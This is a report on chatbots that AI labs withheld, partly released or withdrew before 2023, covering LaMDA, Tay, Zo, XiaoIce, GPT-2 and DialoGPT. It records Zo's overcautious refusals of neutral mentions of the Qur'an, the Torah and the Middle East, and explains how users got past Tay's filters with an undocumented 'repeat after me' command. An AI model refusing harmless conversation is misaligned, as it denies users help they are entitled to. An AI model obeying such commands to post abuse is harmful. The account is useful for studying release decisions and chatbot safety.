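# Chatbots that AI labs withheld or withdrew before 2023

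## What counts as withholding or withdrawing a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Between 2016 and 2022, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others built chatbots, or language models that could serve as chatbots, and then limited who could use them. Some companies never opened a finished system to the public, while others published only parts of one or took it down within days of putting it online. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, any lab that withheld a chatbot did so while a competitor's was in wide public use.

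In this report, withholding a chatbot means finishing the model and choosing not to give the public access to it, and withdrawing one means closing public access after launch. To understand these decisions, it helps to know what a finished chatbot consists of and how a lab can let other people use it.

### From language model to chatbot

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. Google's LaMDA is a convenient example because *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage of its construction. Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its predictions, and the largest LaMDA had about 137 billion of them. A model at this stage can continue almost any text, but it also reproduces the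 abuse and falsehood in its training data. *LaMDA* reports that making the model bigger did little to improve safety.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Google hired crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to converse with the model, and had other crowdworkers rate its replies. For quality, they judged whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting. "Me too" is a sensible reply to "I love Eurovision", but it isn't specific because it would fit many other remarks. For safety, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations. Some were natural, some touched on sensitive topics, and in some the crowdworker tried to provoke a reply that broke Google's safety objectives. The model learned from all these ratings to predict how a person would rate a reply, including replies it had generated itself.

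Those predictions do their work when a user types a message. The model generates several candidate replies. The system discards every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a cut-off, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where P is the predicted probability that raters would apply the label. The top candidate wins.

LaMDA also had a step meant to reduce hallucination, which means fluent statements that are false or have no source. The model could send queries to a search system and rewrite its draft to fit the results. In one conversation, its draft said the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, whose active years ended before her first solo exhibition. After two queries, the model replaced the claim with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement. With this step, known sources supported 73.2%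 of the replies that contained factual claims, a share that Thoppilan and colleagues call groundedness.

The safety filter is also imperfect, because it relies on predictions learned from examples. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their adversarial testers found the common problems and missed the rare ones. After this process, a lab can therefore estimate how often its chatbot fails on average, but it knows much less about the worst thing the chatbot will produce once millions of people use it.

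### Forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, from use only by the developer to full public release of the weights, code and training data. Six forms of access matter for the chatbots of this period, listed here roughly by how many people they reach.

| Form of access | What outsiders get | What the lab can take back |
|---|---|---|
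| Paper only | A description, test scores and sample conversations | Nothing; the published method stays public |
| Staff testing | Nothing, unless employees talk | All access |
| Invited testers | Conversations with a model on the lab's computers, sometimes on set topics | All access, person by person |
| API | A channel through which paying or approved developers send text to the hosted model and build products on it | Any developer's access, or any single feature |
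| Public demo | A website where anyone can try the hosted model | All access, though not the screenshots |
| Downloadable weights | A copy to run, alter and pass on | Only the lab's own download link |

Solaiman ranks the demo below the API because a demo user can do little more than type and read, while an API customer can probe the model systematically and sometimes fine-tune it. Ranking them by audience would reverse the order, since a demo reaches more people. The ranking by audience is more relevant to a company's risk of embarrassment, and Solaiman's is more relevant to how much a determined researcher or abuser could do with the model.

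Everything in the table except the paper and the last row is reversible. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The lab keeps the model, so it can watch how people use it, shut out those who break the rules, and remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) suggests similar controls for a small research demo, such as a password, a minimum age, a cap on the number of users, and closure if testers discover a new kind of harm. Weights are information, so anyone who receives a copy can keep it and pass it on, even if the lab later changes its mind.

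Model weights can leak even when a lab restricts downloads to approved people. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022 and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. Within about a week a download link for the whole package was on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and users were hosting copies on other sites while Meta filed takedown requests. Licence terms are also weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open models, which their licence prohibited. Solaiman still considers gating worthwhile because it creates some barrier. But a lab that sends weights to selected researchers should plan for them to become public.

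### Withholding, partial release and withdrawal

Google withheld Meena, a chatbot it announced in January 2020. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) reported strong results but declined to offer a research demo, citing safety and bias challenges.

Partial releases include staged releases and releases that leave out a component. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, starting with the smallest. The same year, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the code needed to produce text from it.

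For withdrawal the best-known case is Tay, which Microsoft launched and shut down in March 2016 after it produced offensive messages.

Some cases are hard to classify under one label. Meta withdrew the demo of its science model Galactica in November 2022 but said that the models remained available to researchers, Vice reported. The label can also depend on the date. When Google announced Meena, Adiwardana and Luong wrote that the company might release the model's weights in the coming months, which left open whether Google was refusing to release them or only delaying.

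"Finished" is also vague. Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA as a recipe and said it was not the final version, but a developer can say that of almost any model. A workable test is whether the lab was already reporting the model's results or relying on it for its own work, because a lab in that position was choosing to keep the public out.

### Why labs hold chatbots back

Labs most readily cite fear of harm to users as their reason. Dinan and colleagues divide the harm into three kinds. A chatbot may generate hateful content itself, which they call the Tay effect. It may agree with a user's hateful remark, which they name after ELIZA, an early program that echoed its users' words back to them. Or it may give unsafe advice in a situation that calls for an expert. Their example of this comes from a study of voice assistants, in which a participant taking an opioid painkiller asked Siri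 how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking until ten was fine. The study's researchers rated the potential harm as death. A filter for offensive language would not have caught Siri's reply.

Reputational risk is the harm a company expects to its own name and its other products. At a meeting in December 2022, employees asked Google's leaders whether the company had missed its chance by keeping LaMDA back. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean answered that a company of Google's size had to move conservatively because of the risk to its reputation, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT because of ‘risk’*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that Dean also spoke of bias, toxicity and safety at the meeting. The two motives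 overlap, since a chatbot that harms users also damages its maker's reputation.

The remaining motive is fear of starting a race, in which one lab's release leads rivals to rush out their own. This risk is just as great when the model is well behaved, because it depends on how other companies react. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) links that choice to a wish not to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

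A lab may withhold a finished chatbot because it fears harm, damage to its reputation, or a race with other labs. These reasons look the same from outside, but they differ in what should lead the lab to release. A lab that fears harm should wait for a safer model or a narrower use. One that fears for its reputation can release once the public tolerates a chatbot's mistakes, or once looking slow does more damage than looking careless. A lab that fears a race has less reason to wait once a rival releases something comparable, even if its own model has not improved. ChatGPT's release affected reputation and racing but did not make any other lab's model safer. So if a lab had cited harm and then released its chatbot soon after ChatGPT, the question is whether it had a new safety result.

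Any of these can have an ordinary commercial motive. OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models only through an API, and Shevlane describes the motives as partly commercial and partly a concern about misuse such as mass-produced disinformation. Keeping weights private also protects a company's product, so that choice alone is weak evidence of caution.

### What a release threshold would look like

A release threshold is the condition, written or unwritten, that a lab requires a model to meet before release. In its clearest form it names a test, a score and the people who do the measuring. LaMDA's developers had most of this. They took 1,458 turns from conversations that people had designed to provoke the model, and counted a reply as safe if at least two of three raters found no breach of each safety objective. What they lacked was a pass mark. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that the model remained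 well short of human performance on safety and groundedness, and attached no score at which the public would get access. (The cut-off in LaMDA's filter decides whether a user sees a particular reply. It has no bearing on whether the public sees the model.)

A general principle, by contrast, can support either releasing a chatbot or withholding it. Google's AI Principles, from which LaMDA's safety objectives derive, include a commitment to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. No model trained on web text meets that completely, and no particular number of failures establishes a breach. An executive's judgement is an even looser standard. "It's super important we get this right," Dean told Google's staff, which left Google's leaders to decide what "right" meant and when they had achieved it.

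A numerical threshold lets other people check whether the lab met it and notice if the lab moves it, but it does not guarantee a good decision. Thoppilan and colleagues criticise their own safety score for merging many objectives into one figure and for counting mild and grave lapses the same. A chatbot could pass such a test comfortably and still, on rare occasions, tell someone in crisis the wrong thing. Dinan and colleagues also warn that people's judgements of risk differ from engineering metrics, and that people are unlikely to accept even small risks for large gains.

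Anthropic's condition for Claude was different. The company explained in 2023 that it began deploying the model once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. This was a threshold of sorts, but Anthropic's competitors controlled when it was met. If every lab adopted the same rule, the least cautious lab would determine when all of them deployed their models.

No outside body set a common standard. Solaiman, writing after ChatGPT's release, found no agreed definition of responsible release and no organisation whose job was to produce one.

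### The limits of the record

Solaiman notes that a fully closed model may be unknown outside a small group within its developer, so her survey covers only systems that someone had publicised. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) mentions in passing that Hugging Face, a company best known for sharing models, had decided not to release some of its internal ones. It is unknown how many similar decisions went unmentioned. Google and DeepMind account for the most closed systems in Solaiman's survey, but they also published papers about models they did not release, and a company that said nothing about a chatbot it had withheld would not be counted.

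Publishing a paper about a withheld model does not let outsiders inspect it either. The lab chooses what to show, and Thoppilan and colleagues themselves label some of their sample conversations as cherry-picked. Dinan and colleagues observe that keeping Meena closed made it hard for other researchers to reproduce Google's experiments. Outsiders therefore had to trust Google about how good and how dangerous the model was.

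Press accounts fill some gaps, but many rely on unnamed employees, and readers cannot judge how much those employees saw or whether they had lost an internal argument. Several articles may also draw on a single report. The Independent and Gizmodo both took their account of Google's staff meeting from CNBC, so their agreement adds little evidence that the account is accurate. A February article in Fortune (2023) also relied on CNBC, for an internal memo in which a Google team was asked to prioritise a response to ChatGPT. Google declined to confirm that it was preparing a public chatbot.

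Recollections need the most care because the people offering them know how things turned out. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company had held Claude back in 2022 for fear of setting off an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported. His account is compatible with what Anthropic wrote in March 2023, but it is more dramatic, and he presents a late start as a sacrifice. Both accounts came after ChatGPT. Adiwardana and Luong's explanation for Meena is better evidence in this respect because they published it almost three years before ChatGPT gave any lab a reason to defend having waited.

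## Tay and Microsoft's other chatbots, 2016 to 2019

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay online on 23 March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later. The company wanted to reach Americans aged 18 to 24, so it made Tay write like a 19-year-old girl and placed it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft called the project research on "conversational understanding". Users could chat with Tay, play simple games, or send it a photograph and get back a joke caption.

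Tay's developers trained it on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," the Microsoft researcher Kati London said before launch, in an interview quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. How Tay learned from conversations is less clear. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its language to each person. If that was all it did, abusive users would mostly have spoiled their own chats. But a few of them could have spoiled Tay for everybody if it could also use one person's words in replies to others.

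### The first day

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) gives the most detailed timeline, based on tweets and 4chan threads. The first thread about Tay appeared on 4chan's politics board at 11 a.m. on launch day. For nearly six hours, people there baited the bot more or less at random, with little effect beyond some laughs. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user accidentally found an undocumented command, "repeat after me", that made Tay post whatever the user typed next. Instructions were on 4chan five minutes later.

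By that evening Tay's account had praised Hitler and endorsed conspiracy theories about the 11 September 2001 attacks. It had also insulted Zoë Quinn, a game developer often targeted by the online harassment campaign Gamergate. Tay signed off just after midnight, and Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst posts. Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times in 16 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

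### Repeated posts and generated posts

Many of Tay's worst tweets repeated users' words, as The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) concluded from a search of the bot's tweets. Probably the most notorious, a call for genocide, also seems to have been a repetition, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets*. Users then shared screenshots, which could leave out the request that prompted the tweet.

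Tay also wrote offensive posts that nobody had asked it to repeat. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay answered that it was made up. It called Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another, and The Verge found that nobody had asked it to repeat either remark. The caption feature failed differently, decorating a photograph of Hitler as it would any other face.

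It is much harder to establish whether Tay learned its abuse from users that day. BuzzFeed News and IEEE Spectrum both state that it did, and IEEE Spectrum gives the Gervais reply as an example. The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space first held the same view but withdrew it within hours, having found no case in which text fed to Tay through the repeat command came back later in another conversation. On the blogger's account, the Gervais reply was an ordinary failure of text generation, in which Tay joined related words from its training data into a nonsensical sentence. The blogger relied on public tweets and had no access to Tay's code, so this finding doesn't rule out that Tay learned from users. Six months later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, leaned towards the view that it had. He told Quartz that AI had to withstand a "corpus attack", an attempt to pollute the text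 a system learns from, but he was speaking generally and didn't identify a post that resulted from one.

### What Microsoft had tested

Microsoft's explanation changed over the first three days. On Thursday the company said Tay was a learning project and some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (Ingram, 2016). It later blamed a coordinated effort by some users. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of the company's research arm, apologized and gave a fuller account in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

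Lee said that before launch the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". That aim partly explains what went wrong, because a team checking whether conversation is enjoyable will recruit people who want to enjoy it, and they have little reason to find out what Tay will repeat. Lee admitted to a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for Microsoft's failure to foresee the problem. *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), in The Washington Post, pointed out that he did not specify what the team had overlooked.

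Tay had some filters for vulgarity, according to Microsoft sources who spoke to BuzzFeed News, although some journalists concluded from its output that it had no filters at all. The public radio station WBOI (2016), for example, remarked that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Tay also began to answer questions about Gamergate with one of a few nearly identical sentences condemning it, which suggests a prepared response. One exchange suggests how users got past the filters. Tay declined to comment when a user tried to draw it into an antisemitic remark, but the same user then succeeded by using "repeat after me". The most likely explanation is that Microsoft filtered the replies Tay composed but forgot to apply the filters to text that users told it to repeat.

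Lee listed kinds of test but gave no score that Tay had to reach before release and no kind of output that would have stopped the launch. Microsoft also expected some offence. "Tay is going to offend somebody," Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that developed it, said that March in an interview published a week after launch in *Clippy's Back* (Bass, 2016). Cheng said afterwards that the team had probably focused too much on the technical challenges and too little on the social one. In the Quartz interview, Nadella argued that Tay was a prototype and that nobody had promised perfection, but he conceded that the public no longer distinguished a prototype from a product. Calling Tay research did not lower the standard it needed to meet, because a prototype on Twitter can insult people as much as a finished product can.

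### The return that Microsoft promised

Lee wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that "we can better anticipate malicious intent". This was also a release threshold, but it depended on Microsoft's own confidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had reached it.

Within five days, on 30 March, Tay's account became public again and tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. It then got stuck replying to itself, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second and filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, Fortune (2016) reported. Microsoft made the account private and said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, according to The Independent's *TayTweets*. The episode did little harm compared with the first, but it showed that Microsoft had poor control over who could reach the model even while repairing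 it.

On the same day, Nadella opened Microsoft's annual developer conference with a plan to put chatbots into many of the company's products. He told the audience that a bot should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful. Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* noted that Tay had failed this test. Bass reported that Microsoft still intended to rerelease Tay once it could make the bot safe. Microsoft never did, and there is no public record of the company saying that it had met Lee's condition.

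Microsoft released Zo, a successor to Tay, in December 2016. Zo was initially available only on Kik, and Fortune (2016) found the reason unclear. One advantage of a messaging app is that a bad reply reaches one person or group, whereas a tweet is immediately public. Microsoft later extended Zo to other services, including Skype, Facebook Messenger and Twitter.

The main change in Zo was that it shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects. If a user persisted, it left with a line such as "im better than u bye". Blocking these topics protected Microsoft from a repeat of Tay, but it also cut off people who had said nothing objectionable. In a 2018 article, the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin called Zo politically correct "to the worst possible extreme" and showed that it refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, however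 neutral, while it allowed discussion of Christianity. A Muslim or Jewish user could therefore be rebuked for mentioning their religion when a Christian would not be.

The blocks also failed to stop some offensive replies. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was very violent. A filter that looks for sensitive words in the user's message will miss an offensive reply to a message without such words, and will also block innocent remarks that contain them. Microsoft kept Zo running for more than two years afterward. It closed the bot in stages in 2019, beginning with Twitter, Skype and Kik in March and ending with GroupMe in September.

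### XiaoIce and the Chinese precedent

Microsoft had reason to expect better of Tay. In 2014 it had launched a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, and Lee wrote that the company hoped to repeat that success in the United States. Bass reported that XiaoIce had 40 million users after 18 months and that conversations with it averaged about 23 exchanges. Fortune's launch-day article on Tay gave a figure of 15 million for people using XiaoIce through the social network Weibo. Even the lower figure is a large audience, and BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had seen nothing like the Tay affair in China or in Japan, where it ran a similar bot.

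The figures show that many people liked talking to XiaoIce, but they are much weaker evidence of how a similar bot would cope with people who set out to make it misbehave. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times account of young Chinese people who turned to XiaoIce after a broken heart or a lost job, and who often told it that they loved it. People looking for comfort don't probe for hidden commands, so a million such conversations could go smoothly without testing how the bot would handle users from a 4chan thread.

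XiaoIce and Tay also operated in different settings. Nadella said in September 2016 that Microsoft "didn't face the same thing in China" because social conversation there was different. He left out that China's government censors online speech and that people can get into trouble for what they post. Users therefore have a reason to hold back, and platforms have a reason to remove provocative material quickly. On American Twitter in 2016, an anonymous troll could reach a large audience at very little risk. XiaoIce's record might have justified a small English-language trial, but it could not show that Tay was ready for an open platform.

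XiaoIce also proved less safe in China than its record suggested, because different things counted as unsafe there. In the summer of 2017, the internet company Tencent removed BabyQ, made by the Beijing firm Turing Robot, and XiaoBing, which is XiaoIce's Chinese name, from its messaging service QQ. Screenshots had circulated in which BabyQ answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and XiaoBing said its "China dream" was to go to America. Reuters reported that Tencent confirmed the removal but did not mention these replies, so the political motive is an inference, though a strong one.

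The platform's owner carried out this withdrawal, which protected the platform from official displeasure. Few people outside China would have called either reply harmful, and a filter designed to catch American racism would have let both through.

### An attack or a design failure

Microsoft called the Tay affair a coordinated attack, and people on 4chan and its sister board 8chan did share instructions and urge each other on. Six months later, Nadella still spoke of a "concerted attack". By this account, the company had tested in good faith, had a reassuring precedent in China, and met a hostile crowd that no laboratory study could have reproduced.

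The attack needed very little coordination, though. In the blog's timeline, users worked together for hours with almost no success until one person found the command by chance. After that, anyone could use it by typing three words. Walker (2016) called the function "a poorly conceived piece of programming". The blogger found the same command in the scripts for ALICE, a much earlier chatbot, and suspected that Tay's developers had left it in from an early stage. BuzzFeed News instead described it as a deliberate game. In either case, a tester trying to misuse Tay would probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

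Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, make a broader case against Microsoft. They argue that nobody can fully predict the behaviour of software that changes in response to its users, because it keeps changing after its developers have tested it. Developers should therefore expect surprises and guard against them before release, as the three had already warned in 2008 and 2011. This argument doesn't fit the repeat command well, since copying text on request involves no learning and works the same way every time. But Microsoft's position is worse for that, because ordinary software testing could have caught the flaw.

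Miller and colleagues also suggest that Microsoft staff should have monitored Tay's first day closely enough that the public saw none of the offensive posts. Tay tweeted about 100 times a minute, so checking every tweet before it appeared, at ten seconds each, would have occupied about 17 people at any moment. Microsoft could have afforded that, or it could have slowed the bot down or admitted fewer users.

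Better filters alone would not have been enough. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a Twitter bot, told Popular Science in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that no finite list of banned words would solve the problem, and that a list of approved replies would defeat the purpose of a chatbot. Zo's later behavior supported his view. Microsoft therefore probably could not have prevented every reply like the one about Gervais. But it could have prevented most of the damage by removing one command and starting with a smaller audience, which suggests that Tay was mainly a design failure. Nadella likened the episode to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic to take it offline. His comparison supports the same conclusion, because engineers expect such attacks and build websites to withstand them.

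### Tay as a warning

Other labs treated Tay as a warning about open conversation with strangers. Google staff cited Tay in later arguments over the company's own chatbots, researchers at Meta worked on making bots more robust to hostile users, and Dinan and colleagues named a class of failure after it. Discussing Tay in the Quartz interview, Nadella asked whether a company should launch "in a different corpus first and watch", which amounts to a staged release.

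Microsoft remained willing to release chatbots after Tay and launched Zo within nine months. Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, quotes the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for its work on responsible AI. Scott said the lesson had not been that Microsoft should never do such a thing again. He credited the principles it developed after Tay with reducing internal resistance when OpenAI's technology became available for Bing Chat. If he is right, the failure made Microsoft quicker to launch its next big chatbot. But Scott said this in the week that Microsoft unveiled the new Bing, when the company had an incentive to present Tay as good preparation.

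## Partial releases from GPT-2 to BlenderBot, 2019 and 2020

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only its smallest version. GPT-2 is a text generator that continues whatever passage a user gives it, not a chatbot. It belongs in this history because other labs copied the way OpenAI released it and Microsoft soon built a chatbot from the versions OpenAI had published.

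### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion weights. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing messages. People could already write all of these by hand, but the worry was that a machine would make them much cheaper to produce.

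The savings were limited because a propagandist would still have needed someone to discard GPT-2's failures. Users typically needed a few tries to get a good passage, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Even on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

OpenAI released the small GPT-2 model with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It kept back the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model but expected few to do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI promised to revisit the subject publicly in six months.

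In May it adopted a plan that it called staged release, which meant publishing larger versions over time and studying the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the released version | OpenAI's position at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The full model could be misused, and there was no schedule for releasing it |
| May | 355 million | This version was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model |
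| August | 774 million | Readers found the text convincing, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

For the May release, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help this took, the demand for beneficial uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It set no cut-off for any of them, so only OpenAI could tell whether a model met its threshold for release. OpenAI also had no control over other groups' work. It argued that many of them could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, which made holding that version back less useful whatever its risks.

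### What OpenAI learned between stages

OpenAI shared the two largest versions with outside partners before publishing them. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how well software could detect text from fine-tuned versions.

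OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in the Cornell research judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work. This made the test a more realistic measure of the threat, but it also made GPT-2 look better than it was alone. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

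By November OpenAI drew a different lesson from Cornell's work. Readers had given the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. The small difference between the top two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A weakness of this reasoning is that the 774-million version was the baseline only because OpenAI had already published it. If a lab always compares a model with its own previous release, many small increases can add up to a large one.

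The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and used it to generate propaganda for each. They showed that extremists could use the model this way, but did not show that any had.

There was still no reliable way to detect machine-written text. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. That is too low when people write most of the articles being checked. If a detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and 10 in every 1,000 articles are machine-written, it will flag nine or ten of those and about 50 written by people, so roughly five out of six flagged articles will be human-written. OpenAI agreed that 95% was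 not enough for a detector to work alone, but it published the full model, partly to help researchers improve detection.

OpenAI had also looked for actual misuse and found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or incidents. This is useful evidence about the smaller versions but weaker evidence about the full model, which the public did not yet have. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more coherent.

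Other groups had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 would have protected little. OpenAI also said it had stuck to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release. Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, describes staged release as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI used its time, but it also chose who could examine the model. The Stanford report warns that outside researchers may hesitate to publish unflattering results if the lab can end their access. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets a model early, but OpenAI had no such board. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plans, but it did not say what kind of findings.

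### Was the fear exaggerated?

In August 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that if researchers one day built far more powerful systems, they would need past examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

Clark's reply would justify a rehearsal even if GPT-2 was harmless, so it doesn't answer Etzioni's point about GPT-2. The record somewhat favours Etzioni on that point. Nine months of monitoring found no clear case of misuse, and several groups reproduced the model without causing a visible disaster. But OpenAI had predicted a risk, with stated uncertainty, and had withheld the version most likely to cause harm, so the monitoring can't show what would have happened if it had released the full model in February.

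The rehearsal needed other labs to take part, and some did. Hugging Face released a conversational demo based on GPT-2 in May 2019 but withheld its large model. Researchers at Etzioni's own institute and the University of Washington built a similar text generator, GROVER, and also held back the large versions. In August the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its generator, noting that this matched the size of the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2.

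These labs were restrained, but they judged caution by each other's releases. Once one lab published a larger model, the size that counted as cautious would rise for all of them. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later acknowledged that staged release had caused debate. She found no standard length for the stages and wrote that serious research on social effects usually takes many weeks or months, and sometimes years. Because the labs compared themselves with each other, a lab could take that long only if its rivals also waited.

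### DialoGPT and the missing code

Microsoft introduced DialoGPT on 1 November 2019, four days before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2. Microsoft's researchers trained models with GPT-2's design on 147 million conversational exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. They made versions in the three sizes that OpenAI had already published, training some from scratch and starting others from GPT-2's weights. In February, OpenAI had listed better dialogue systems among GPT-2's benefits.

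DialoGPT was good at single replies. *DIALOGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reported that judges who compared the middle-sized version with a real Reddit user found the person's reply more human-like in 50% of cases and the model's in 45%. A version with a better method of choosing replies narrowly beat the humans, perhaps because real Reddit replies are often eccentric. One judge, for example, complained that a popular internet joke did not seem human.

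Microsoft published DialoGPT's weights and training code but left out the code that generates replies. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues cited "occasional toxic outputs" as the reason. They had removed training examples containing phrases from a long list of offensive language and excluded many Reddit forums likely to contain such language, but the model could still produce offensive text or agree with an unethical remark.

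The missing code, called a decoder, turns the model's predictions into sentences. The weights alone give only the probability of each possible next token. For a user's message S and a reply T made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model assigns the whole reply the probability

P(T | S) = P(x₁ | S) × P(x₂ | S, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | S, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The decoder chooses a token, adds it to the text, runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities, and repeats this until the model produces an end marker. In Microsoft's preferred method, the decoder generates 16 candidate replies, picking each token at random from the ten most likely. A second model then estimates how likely the user's message is given each reply. "I don't know" scores badly because it could follow almost any message. The decoder sends the reply with the best score.

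The second model takes a lot of work to train, but Microsoft published it too. The basic loop is simple and works for any model of this type. OpenAI had released code for it nine months earlier with the first version of GPT-2, so programmers who wanted to run DialoGPT had most of what they needed.

Outsiders wrote the missing decoders for DialoGPT. On 6 January 2020, 66 days after the project began, Microsoft added a list of them to the project's web page, *DialoGPT* (2019). One connected the model to the messaging app Telegram. The first outside decoder must have appeared before then, because a version of the page without the list already pointed readers to discussions of such decoders. On 10 March Microsoft announced that DialoGPT was available through Hugging Face's software library, which let anyone talk to it by writing a few lines of code. The page also came to mention a ten-line decoder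 from Hugging Face.

Microsoft ran a demo with controls against toxic replies, but only invited people could use it, while anyone could download the weights and attach a decoder with no filter. Microsoft said that it was working on a decoder that would prevent toxic replies. The project page still includes the words "stay tuned," but Microsoft no longer maintains it.

The arrangement helped Microsoft's reputation more than it helped the public. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the "onus" of building a decoder lay with the user and that offensive output did not reflect Microsoft's views. Three years after Tay, a company could reasonably want to distance itself from its model's output. Microsoft also had a research motive, since Zhang and colleagues wanted others to study the model's faults and find remedies.

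Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Washington used DialoGPT and GPT-3 to add replies to 2,000 Reddit threads (The Next Web, 2021). Paid workers marked whether each reply was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier comments. The researchers found that DialoGPT agreed with offensive comments more often than with safe ones, a fault Zhang and colleagues had warned about.

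### BlenderBot and the comparison with Meena

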